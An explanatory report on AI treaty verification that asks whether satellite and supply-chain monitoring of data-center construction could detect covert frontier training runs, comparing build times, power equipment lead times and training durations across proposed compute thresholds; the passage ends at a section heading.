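# Data-center construction as the time to detect covert AI training

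## What is the case for watching construction rather than training?

Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit how large an AI system anyone may train. The parties to such an agreement would need a way to detect secret violations. They could look for the forbidden training itself, or look earlier, while the data center that will house it is being built.

The case for watching construction is that building a large data center takes much longer than training a model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the longest training run worth starting at about four and a half months, given how fast chips, methods and budgets now improve. Krawec, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), gives 18 to 30 months as the typical time from a data center's concept to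 its commissioning. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the very largest sites, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI.

Suppose a rival state needs six months to turn the first traces of a violation into good evidence. If those traces come from the training itself, the evidence arrives after the run has ended and produced a file that its owner can copy and hide. But if the state first notices cleared ground at a site that needs another 18 months of work, it will have good evidence a year before any chip there can start training.

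### Training runs, chips and thresholds

Training is the process that produces an AI model. Software works through a large body of data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model in small steps. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Developers train models on AI chips, which are processors that perform very many multiplications at once. To compare sites, analysts usually convert their chips into "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100 chip.

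A cluster is a set of chips wired together to work on one task. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) explains that developers normally keep a cluster under one roof because the machines must exchange their updates to the model after every batch of data, and distance slows the exchange. A data center supplies the cluster with electricity and cooling. Among the largest data centers, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computing equipment draws more than 1,000 megawatts.

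The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers). Training the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A compute threshold is the amount of computation, or the number of chips, above which an agreement's rules apply.

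Where to set the threshold is contested. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found four that name a limit for an outright ban: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. That thousandfold spread matters for watching construction because the limit determines how many chips the smallest banned run would need. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. Even at that theoretical speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy some 16,000 chips for two years, while a run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy sixteen, which fit in a server room. Parshall estimates that the larger run would in practice take roughly 20,000 chips and draw 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes.

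### Why a state might cheat

States may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since restraining only themselves could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason an agreement needs verification. The same fear gives states a motive to cheat. A state that trains in secret while its rivals hold back gains a lead, and the rivals do not know they should respond.

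The temptation to cheat depends on how long a lead lasts. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a sample agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size. He thinks the agreement is plausible if both expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead would be decisive, the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring and the most to gain from a covert training run, meaning a secret run that the agreement forbids or requires to be declared.

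Verifiers concentrate on computing hardware because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and therefore hard to track. Chips are physical objects that verifiers can count and locate, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

### The three tasks of verification

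Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks:

- **Preventing escape from control.** Chips in monitored facilities must not do forbidden work. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements and reruns of declared workloads all serve this end. If doubt remains, inspectors can have the facility switched off. The violation they guard against is diversion, the use of declared chips for a forbidden purpose.
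- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** Every new chip must go from the factory into a monitored facility. Inspectors can hope to follow each one because so few firms make the chips, the memory and the manufacturing machines.
- **Detecting hidden capacity.** Someone must find the existing chips that no party has declared.

Watching construction helps find hidden computing capacity. It doesn't help detect the diversion of existing capacity to covert training, which requires no new building. It can also back up the tracking of new chips, because any chips that tracking misses still need a place to run.

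Koopmanschap and Barten, however, see the search for hidden capacity mainly as a job for the start of the agreement, because if the tracking of new chips works from then on, no further chips reach hidden sites. A secret data center that a state finished before signing has no construction left to watch. The construction argument therefore applies only when a state builds an undeclared site after the agreement takes effect and fills it with chips that it hid at the start or acquired later by evading the trackers.

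That narrower case still involves detecting hidden capacity, the weakest part of the system. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this task is the first to become unworkable as the threshold falls, because inspectors can check known chips one at a time, whereas a small hidden site looks like any other building. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

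### Why the usual tools for watching training do not reach a hidden site

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that record such things as power use. These could reveal a good deal about what a cluster is doing, but the interception devices and sensors can be used only by someone who knows where the cluster is and has access to it. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the first two layers until research on them makes substantial progress. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These can reach an undeclared site, but their success is uncertain.

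Outside observers can learn little about what a working data center is computing. Krawec notes that satellite images of a finished site show few large changes, mostly vehicles, which prove only that staff are present. Electricity use is more informative, and Parshall reports that its pattern over time can distinguish training from running finished models. But detecting that pattern requires readings from the site's meter or the nearby grid, which a state hiding a training run would be unlikely to provide.

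Satellites, by contrast, let one state monitor another without its cooperation. Arms-control negotiators call such methods national technical means. Satellites also reveal nothing about the models or data inside a building, which is an advantage if Daley is right that each additional measure of assurance in an AI agreement may expose strategically valuable secrets.

### The argument in five premises

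The construction phase runs from the first physical or contractual step toward building a data center until its chips can start training.

1. A forbidden training run needs a large cluster. (See "How long does the training itself take?" on making do with fewer chips for longer, and "What if no new data center is needed?" on splitting a cluster into small pieces.)
2. A large cluster needs new construction. (See "What if no new data center is needed?")
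3. Construction is slow compared with training. (See "How long does a large AI cluster take to build, and how far can that be shortened?" and "How long does the training itself take?")
4. Construction is visible to other states. (See "What can be seen from above while a site is being built?" and "What do chip deliveries, grid records and people reveal that images do not?" For precedents, see "How early were secret weapons sites found in the past?")
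5. A finding during construction leaves time to act. (See "How much warning does the construction phase buy?" and "What rules would let states act on an unfinished site?")

All five have to hold for the same site, because a cheat who can get around any one of them can avoid detection.

### Where the premises come from

No published work appears to make this whole argument. It has to be pieced together from papers that also give some of the best reasons to doubt it.

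Much of the field assumes that covert training would need a large cluster. Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and they consider that scope enough to oversee frontier development. Parshall accepts that satellites can easily find a single large site, but asks what happens if a developer spreads the run over hundreds of small sites that exchange updates only occasionally. The assumption also becomes weaker over time. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous capability, so an agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same danger.

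The assumption that a large cluster requires new construction has received much less attention, and it may be the weakest link. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, think it is comparatively easy to disguise a data center as an ordinary industrial building. The equipment can arrive in normal shipments, staff can come and go unnoticed, and the construction itself reveals very little. They also mention mines and excavated cavities, where a builder could pass off the work as civil engineering or mining.

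There is more literature on visibility, and it is mixed. Wasil and colleagues treat an unauthorized data center as a separate violation from unauthorized training, and say that verifiers should be able to detect the "construction or operation" of such a site. Under such a rule, an unauthorized data center would be a breach even when half-built, whatever its owner says it is for. But their discussion of methods focuses on signs of operation, such as waste heat and electricity use, and they do not ask whether a site would be easier to detect during construction.

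Krawec finds satellite images generally better for following construction than for following activity afterwards, since building work changes a wide stretch of land over many months. But she also finds them poorly suited to discovering a data center from scratch, because even very large halls can look too generic to identify. The images are therefore much more useful to a state that already suspects a particular site than to one that must search a whole country. The latter would need another way to find the location, and *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists building permits, leases on new sites and requests for grid connections as candidates.

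Teague and colleagues come closest to the full argument, though only for one unusual kind of site. They ask whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. Other states might never find the capsules once they are working, because the sea disperses the heat and satellite cameras and radar can't see a submerged capsule at those depths. Building the site is harder to hide, because it requires shipyards that can make large pressure vessels and ships that can lay heavy power cables. Teague and colleagues associate the shipyard skills with the 14 to 17 countries that can build full-sized submarines, and there may be only 20 to 30 suitable cable ships. Analysts already track both the shipyards and the ships, so Teague and colleagues rate the building stage, along with later maintenance visits, as the best time to catch the project.

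That result is a poor guide to sites on land. The seabed site stands out during construction because it depends on rare ships and yards, while a data center on land uses concrete, steel and contractors that are available almost everywhere. Teague and colleagues say that disguised or underground sites on land may be easier to detect after completion than underwater ones, but that their construction is easier to hide. For the evasion routes they consider more likely, the advantage of looking early is smaller and may disappear.

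The claim that early detection leaves time to act has the least support. Wasil and colleagues want warning before the cheater has gained a meaningful advantage, and Daley asks whether detection under his sample agreement would come soon enough to be useful. Neither estimates how many months a state would need to act. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response for others to specify.

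*Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on deterrence, sets two conditions for a red line, the act that triggers a response. Others must be able to detect when someone crosses it, and staying behind it must prevent the unwanted outcome. A ban on undeclared construction might do well on the first condition, at least for large sites in the open. It meets the second only if the forbidden training run requires new construction.

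## How long does a large AI cluster take to build, and how far can that be shortened?

A commercial developer in the United States usually takes 12 to 30 months to get a large new data center running. The fastest known case took about four months, but that developer used an existing building and brought in generators by truck. A state planning a covert training run would want to get as close to four months as possible. How close it could get depends on which steps slow an ordinary project and whether a government can skip them.

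### Measured build times

Published figures differ partly because analysts count from different starting points. Krawec's Federation of American Scientists report gives 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The data firm Sightline Climate puts typical build times at 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), apparently counting from the start of construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), of the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, warn in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data center.

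Epoch AI tracks individual American sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures build time from the first land clearing or building work until the site shows signs of running. Outsiders can't see chips being installed, so Epoch assumes by default that a site starts up 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Its estimates of just over a year to about 3.6 years therefore depend partly on this assumption.

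*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the widest comparison between countries. It estimates how long a 100-megawatt site takes in each of ten countries, from the project's announcement (or the reported start of construction) until the first chips run. The United Arab Emirates is fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. The United Kingdom takes 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. These figures leave out earlier work on land and planning permission, and outside the United States they are sometimes based on very few projects. The estimate for sites on the Indian grid relies mostly on two projects by one company.

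The American estimate is the best supported. Phillips-Robins and colleagues split 20 sites from Epoch's data by power source and found that sites generating their own electricity took 13 months on average, while those that waited for the grid took 25. They then raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, because grid queues have grown since and Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects. The two groups may differ in other ways too, but a gap of a year suggests that many developers spend longer waiting for electricity than they need for construction.

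### The steps and their durations

A developer needs land, building permits and a source of power. In the United States, anyone who burns gas on site also needs an air permit, which can take a year or more even in Texas, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). Approval time depends heavily on the type of plant. Fuel cells pollute far less than gas turbines, and *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) found a Texas filing for 560 megawatts of fuel cells that was approved in under four weeks. The developers of Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in New Mexico, applied in November 2025 to run gas turbines. After receiving 7,155 public comments, they withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells.

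Connecting to the grid can take far longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years in several American metropolitan areas. Grid operators must study how each large new user would affect the network, and speculative applications lengthen the queue. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by 2028 more than half of the data centers added each year in the United States will rely on on-site power instead of the grid.

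Generating power on site also involves long waits for equipment. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues put the wait for small and medium gas turbines at 12 to 36 months, and for piston engines at 15 to 24 months. A small turbine then takes two to four weeks to install, and a heavy engine up to ten months. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a Mitsubishi Power executive put delivery times for the largest turbines at up to five years. The plant around such a turbine takes another two years or more to build and test. Gas also has to reach the site. A 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana, which will feed the power stations supplying a Meta campus, is scheduled to take 19 months from federal filing to first service.

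Whatever the source of power, the site needs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that distribute the current and cut it off in a fault. *Mind the gap* (Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske) reports that in mid-2025 American buyers waited on average 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 44 weeks for switchgear. The consultancy PwC has since put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, according to pv magazine USA (2026).

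It isn't clear how much of that time is manufacturing and how much is waiting behind other orders. In Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, a transformer broker says there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation unit 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He has a commercial interest in saying so. But Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* also gives lead times of more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest, which is consistent with a minimum of roughly a year, plus time spent waiting behind other orders.

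The best public record of how long the building itself takes is Krawec's series of satellite images of a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Ground work was under way by mid-October 2024. The foundations were still incomplete in April 2025, the steel frame was nearly finished in August, and the roof was well advanced by mid-November. Going from open ground to a mostly enclosed building therefore took about 13 months. The developer had promised to complete the whole facility within 15 months, but later moved the first phase to December 2026.

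Installing the cooling equipment often takes longer than putting up the building's shell. At a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, the shell went up very quickly, but in September 2025 Knuhtsen and colleagues could see only half the chillers for the first 50 megawatts being installed on the roof. Workers were still installing the other half in mid-December.

Chips usually arrive at the end, because they are the most expensive part and no developer wants them sitting idle. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by December. Installing the racks and connecting the network both fall within Epoch's 150 days. The commissioning tests, in which engineers run the power, cooling and computing equipment together, can stretch this. They were one of the things that made the New Jersey site late. (On how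 a cheat might obtain the chips, see "What do chip deliveries, grid records and people reveal that images do not?")

### Two worked timelines

Most of these steps can run in parallel. Large developers now order transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site, so manufacturers can make the equipment during construction. The opening date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence.

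The table gives an illustrative schedule for two American sites that generate their own electricity from gas. It uses the durations above, with a fast transformer supplier, and assumes that the developer applies for permits, places all orders and starts clearing ground in month 0. The smaller site has a gas pipeline nearby, while the gigawatt campus, ten times the size, has to wait for a new one.

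| Step | 100-megawatt site (months) | Gigawatt campus (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | 0–12 | 0–12 |
| Switchgear ordered and delivered | 0–10 | 0–10 |
| Transformers ordered and delivered | 0–14 | 0–14 |
| Generators ordered, delivered and installed | 0–13 | 0–16, then in batches |
| New gas pipeline | none needed | 0–19 |
| First building, from clearing to roof | 0–13 | 0–13 |
| Cooling, racks, chips, network and tests | 13–18 | 13–18 |
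| First chips running | 18 | 19 |
| Whole site running | 30 | about 32 |

The steps for the smaller site would take 67 months one after another, but they take 18 when run in parallel, the same figure Phillips-Robins and colleagues reached for American sites with their own power. The critical path is constructing the building and then fitting out its interior. But if the transformers take the average 128 weeks, they arrive in month 30 and the finished building sits unused for a year, so faster construction would not get the site running any sooner.

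The gigawatt campus takes barely longer to start operating, because it consists of similar buildings that the developer can open one by one. In the last two rows, full operation comes roughly a year after first operation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a year for a 100-megawatt site, and Holbrook and colleagues expect a little more at Project Jupiter.

Real campuses can be built faster than this. GlobeSt reports that many of the large sites Epoch AI tracks are planned to reach full capacity within two years. Epoch projected that Colossus 2, the Memphis campus of Elon Musk's company xAI, would need only 12 months to reach a gigawatt, according to Quartz (2026). The site has since reached or nearly reached that level. Epoch puts its computing equipment at 946 megawatts, and cooling and other overhead typically add 20 to 50%.

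A data center's size seems to affect its construction time less than it used to. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a study of 138 American projects due in 2025, found that large campuses were often built as fast as smaller sites or faster. However, large campuses made up 94% of the sample, so there were few smaller sites to compare them with.

A covert training run can start once enough chips are running, which can be long before the campus is complete. OpenAI switched on the first phase at Abilene after 13 months. That phase had 147 megawatts, more than four times what Parshall estimates for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

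### Projects that run late

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that about 40% of American data center projects due that year might finish more than three months late. The estimate came from SynMax, which compares satellite images with permits, company statements and interviews (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, 2026). Construction executives blamed a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters. OpenAI and Oracle denied that their projects were behind.

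SynMax measured delay against the dates that companies had announced, but it also found that construction has become faster, which leaves less time to catch a cheat while a site is being built. In its study of projects due in 2025, the median build was about five months shorter than older planning models assume. Projects can be built faster and still open late because developers announce dates they have little chance of meeting. Developers once announced 2026 openings for nearly 600 projects, and SynMax now expects about 200 of them to open that year.

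Knuhtsen and colleagues make the same point more rudely about a similar claim, based on Sightline's data, that half of 2026 capacity faces delay or cancellation. They say that most of the capacity in question had never got past an announcement, and that their own forecasts for the big cloud companies moved by about 1% in six months. (SemiAnalysis, SynMax and Sightline all sell data of this kind, so none of them is a neutral judge of the others.)

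Forecasts of when a site will be ready can be far off. In early April, images of a 1.4-gigawatt site in Shackelford County, Texs, showed six cleared plots, only one of which had signs of construction. SynMax thought even the first building was more likely to be finished in 2027 than in 2026. In September, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was about to start operating there. SemiAnalysis also changed its outlook for Project Jupiter. In June it expected first power in 2029, and in September it expected first gas in the spring of 2027.

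A verifier should therefore find little reassurance in the 40% figure, which mostly reflects optimistic announcements and competition for scarce workers and equipment. A secret state project would make no announcements and could get priority for both workers and equipment.

### Four months in Memphis

In 2024, xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months. This is still the best evidence of how fast a large cluster can be built, so what xAI started with matters.

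xAI built its Colossus 1 cluster in a converted warehouse, which saved the year or so that a new shell takes. The substation next door could supply only 8 megawatts, enough to run about 5,000 of the cluster's 100,000 chips at Parshall's ratio of power to chips.

xAI therefore had to bring in new power. It rented 16-megawatt gas turbines, small enough to move on ordinary trucks, and added 34 truck-mounted engine units from VoltaGrid. Because it rented, xAI did not have to wait for a factory to build the machines, and they took only weeks to set up. The large grid connection came later. In July 2024 the local utility still listed a 150-megawatt substation on its map as a future project, and by May 2025 that substation was supplying 142 megawatts.

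xAI also saved time by getting ahead of its permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it ran turbines before it had formal air permits, and consider the case unrepresentative for that reason. According to Krawec, the company had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. A commercial developer takes a legal risk when it does this. A government building for itself takes none.

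The cooling, racks and network were also new, and xAI installed them in less time than the five months Epoch allows for the interior alone. But the chips' power demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which can wear out turbine and generator shafts, so xAI had to add 150 megawatts of batteries.

The Memphis cluster's record build time is therefore for converting an existing building, with the chips and a fleet of idle generators already available. It does not show that anyone can go from an empty field to 100,000 running chips in four months.

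### What each shortcut saves

Going by the averages above, on-site power saves about a year in the United States. The saving is largest where the grid is full and disappears where a connection is already available, and it depends on finding generators. By September 2026, the earliest open slots for new turbines were after 2030. But Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier, and most of the newer ones make engines. Buyers can also take over someone else's turbine order. In the clearest public example, the buyer paid 16% more than the fixed price, or 46% more with all costs included. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* found developers turning to refurbished industrial turbines and truck-mounted generators, which many expected to have running within a year or two. If the gas pipeline is late, suppliers can truck in compressed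 gas.

Prefabrication moves work from the site to a factory. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that prefabricating the mechanical and electrical systems cuts on-site labor by about 63% and licensed electricians' hours by about 85%. The time this saves is less certain. The developer of the New Jersey campus relied heavily on precast and prefabricated parts and planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months, but it took ten or eleven. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months, and installation and testing took up most of the rest. Knuhtsen and colleagues still call this very fast by industry standards.

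Temporary structures can shorten the wait for the building shell. In 2025 Meta put chips in large climate-controlled tents while the concrete of the permanent buildings was still curing. Workers began clearing the land on April 27, and the first structures stood eight weeks later, compared with a year or more for the building in Ajman. This was the fastest project in SynMax's data, but Meta's 11 projects overall took longer than the industry average, so the speed came from the tents and not from Meta being a faster builder. SynMax also rates the tents as riskier to operate, which might not worry someone who needs them for only one training run.

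Reusing an industrial site can save the most time, since it may provide both the shell and the grid connection. OpenAI plans a data center at a Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, and in *OpenAI Stargate*, Epoch AI expects it to draw on the grid because the plant already has a substation. Some companies now sell or lease land with a grid connection in place. But few old factories drew hundreds of megawatts, so their grid connections may be too small for a large cluster. In Memphis, for example, the building was big enough but the substation wasn't.

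The time saved by each of these shortcuts can't simply be added together, because each one helps only until some other step becomes the critical path. Using a tent instead of a building saves no time if the transformers are a year away, and neither does renting a turbine while the building is still under construction. The fast builders removed several obstacles at once.

### What a state could skip

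A government can waive its own permits, move its project to the front of the queue for grid connections and overrule local objections. In Germany or South Korea, where Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a timeline of 40 months or more, that might save well over a year. It would save much less compared with the fastest American projects, which already avoid most of the legal delay by generating their own power in states that welcome them.

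Evidence from the United Arab Emirates supports this view. Although the country is a wealthy monarchy eager to attract data centers, building one there takes an estimated 22 months, only two fewer than in the United States. In Ajman, the developer promised 15 months, but the first phase took about 26. Neither figure reflects a national emergency, though, and a government that treated a cluster as a military priority could presumably build faster.

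China matters most for an agreement with the United States, but there is little evidence on how fast it can build. The Carnegie paper does not include it among its ten countries. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe modular and prefabricated data centers as well established in China, although they are new to American AI companies. They also report that Chinese manufacturers are quietly relieving the American shortage of heavy electrical equipment, and that xAI probably uses Chinese transformers or breakers. If Chinese factories can spare transformers for American customers, a Chinese state project should not have to wait 128 weeks for one.

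Gas turbines might be harder for China to get. Four Western firms dominate Western production of the blades, and the big turbine manufacturers are sold out for years. But a state with authority over its grid may not need new generators, because it can take electricity from other customers. Even Texas allows a version of this. In May 2026 its regulator approved pairing a 760-megawatt data center with a 1,099-megawatt gas plant, under rules that protect other customers and require the data center to cut its consumption or switch to backup power when the grid operator needs the plant's output. A Chinese ministry could decide to leave other customers without that power.

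Even without delays from permits, queues and power, China would still have to construct the building, fit out its interior and install the equipment. This would take about as long as it takes the fastest American developers today, or perhaps somewhat less because of China's experience with prefabrication. There is no evidence that China could build much faster than they do.

### A range for a determined state

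The estimates below extrapolate from the commercial cases. They assume that the state already has its chips and that neither permits nor money delays construction.

| Starting point | Time until the chips can start | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Existing building, with power available or generators to hand | 4–6 months | xAI in Memphis |
| New site of 50–150 megawatts, equipment in stock | 10–13 months | New Jersey and Abilene |
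| The same site, with equipment still to order | 15–18 months | 100-megawatt timeline above |
| Gigawatt campus, to full size | 12–24 months | Colossus 2 at the fast end |

A determined state would therefore need four to 18 months for a cluster big enough for most forbidden runs, and around a year if it had to build from the ground up. No state has yet tried to build a cluster at wartime speed, so the lower figures could be too high. They could also be too low, because every fast project so far was built in the open. xAI could rent spare machines from any supplier and truck them in by the dozen, which a builder trying to stay hidden could not do without attracting notice.

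Some steps are hard to speed up even with money and authority. A large transformer seems to take about a year to make, even for a customer at the front of the queue, and adding factory capacity takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced a new American transformer plant in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Turbine blades are also hard to produce faster because they need rare alloys and extremely precise machining. Installation and testing have a minimum time too, since crews can't test the cooling under load until the power is on and the chips are in place. Nobody knows exactly what that minimum is, but xAI's four months is the shortest time anyone has managed for a cluster of that size.

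A state can prepare for factory delays by buying transformers, generators and chillers in advance, perhaps for projects that look ordinary. If it has everything in a warehouse when work starts, it can finish in ten to 13 months. Stockpiling doesn't shorten the construction phase, which begins with the first contract, but another state relying on satellites would miss the months spent ordering and storing equipment, and so would have less warning.

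## How long does the training itself take?

The largest AI models whose training time is public each took about three months to train. That is less than the four months xAI needed to build its data center in Memphis, and far less than the year or so a state would need to build one on empty ground. But a cheat who wants a smaller, less noticeable site can use fewer chips and train for longer. The chips are also used for experiments before the training run and for running the model afterwards.

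### The run-time formula

The length of a run depends on its size and on how fast the cluster works:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

The last term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data, other chips or repairs. An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed completes 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

If each H100 completes 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 completes 4 × 10^19. That cluster finishes a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days and a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. With 10,000 chips, the smaller run also takes about 290 days.

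Assuming that chips achieve 40% of their peak speed is somewhat optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for the main stage of training at two Chinese developers. Those developers use H800 chips, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and connections. At 20%, every run takes twice as long. But some developers now train with less precise numbers, which raises the H800's peak speed by about half. The run times in this section could therefore be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

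These figures are still good enough to check other estimates. Parshall estimates 20,000 chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If those chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, the run would take four years, so the estimate only makes sense for a very long run or much faster chips.

### How large a cluster each threshold implies

The table applies the formula to the range of proposed limits, again with H100s at 40%.

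| Size of run | Proposals that ban anything larger | Chips to finish in one month | Chips to finish in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | one | 960 | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | one | 9,600 | 790 |
| 10^26 FLOP | none | 96,000 | 7,900 |
| 10^27 FLOP | two | 960,000 | 79,000 |

The assumption that a forbidden run needs a large cluster is sound at 10^27 FLOP. Finishing in a month would take nearly as much computing capacity as all of Colossus 2. A year-long run would still take 79,000 H100s, which would draw about 120 megawatts, based on Teague and colleagues' estimate that 100,000 H100s need 150 megawatts.

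The assumption that covert training requires noticeable construction fails at 10^24 FLOP. About 1,000 chips are enough for a one-month run, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the power demand of such a site at 1 megawatt. The site would use the same type of cooling units as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A state could probably install the cluster in a building it already owns, with no construction that outsiders would notice. If it were willing to wait a year, it would need only 80 chips, which could fit in a 12-meter container.

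Between these extremes, much depends on how long the cheat is willing to wait. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs a very large data center to finish in a month, but fewer than 8,000 chips to finish in a year. That is slightly below the size, about 10,000 chips, at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites might start to miss data centers. A state could also spread the chips over several sites, though this would slow the training somewhat (see "What if no new data center is needed?").

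*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest limit. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. Several existing models already exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

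The draft agreement prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the agreement doesn't rely on finding large buildings. Sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the size above which a training run requires approval and monitoring, and five years to reach 10^24. A cheat would break the agreement by adding a seventeenth chip, which requires almost no construction.

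The two proposals that ban runs above 10^27 FLOP also limit a cluster's speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits as 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, which correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at their theoretical speed. A speed limit suits the construction argument much better than a limit on the size of the run, because verifiers can check a half-built site against it without guessing how long the owner intends to train. The speed limit may also be the stricter of the two, since a cluster at the lower limit would need about eight years to complete 10^27 FLOP.

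### How long real runs have taken

Epoch AI's list of training times for notable models includes six runs of at least 10^25 FLOP: Llama 3.1 405B (89 days), Grok 3 (90), Nemotron-4 340B (92), GPT-4 (95), Gemini 1.0 Ultra (100) and Mistral Large (104). Grok 3 used about 30 times as much computation as Mistral Large but trained for two weeks less. Developers evidently scaled up their largest runs by adding chips and kept the duration at about three months.

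Smaller runs vary more in length. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi spent 180 days training Falcon-180B with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while ByteDance completed a run of about the same size in 21 days. The Chinese company 01.AI trained Yi-Lightning in 30 days with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the formula implies that this would take about 1,400 H100s. All three runs would break a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP.

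The best-documented large run is Meta's training of Llama 3 405B in 2024. Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day period in which Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Those 54 days seem to cover only part of the run. Epoch AI's total for the model is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 40% of peak speed the cluster would have completed about 3.1 × 10^25 in that time. If the same number of chips ran for the full 89 days that Epoch lists, they averaged about 30% of peak speed.

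No run on that list is more recent than July 2025. For later models, outsiders have a few figures on size and almost none on duration. Epoch AI names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If it also took 90 days, it needed the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s.

Anthropic's models appear to be smaller. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), released in December 2026, gives figures on how well successive Anthropic models predict text. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, the same release states that most of the company's frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the later stages of training, and that some used considerably less. A reply in the thread points out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the most capable ones may have used more.

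This matters a lot for where an agreement sets its compute limit. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed most of the 2026 Claude models, which used about a tenth of that or less. Prohibiting models that capable would require a limit of 10^26 FLOP or lower, which a violator willing to train for longer could exceed with a much smaller data center.

### Why runs do not last for years

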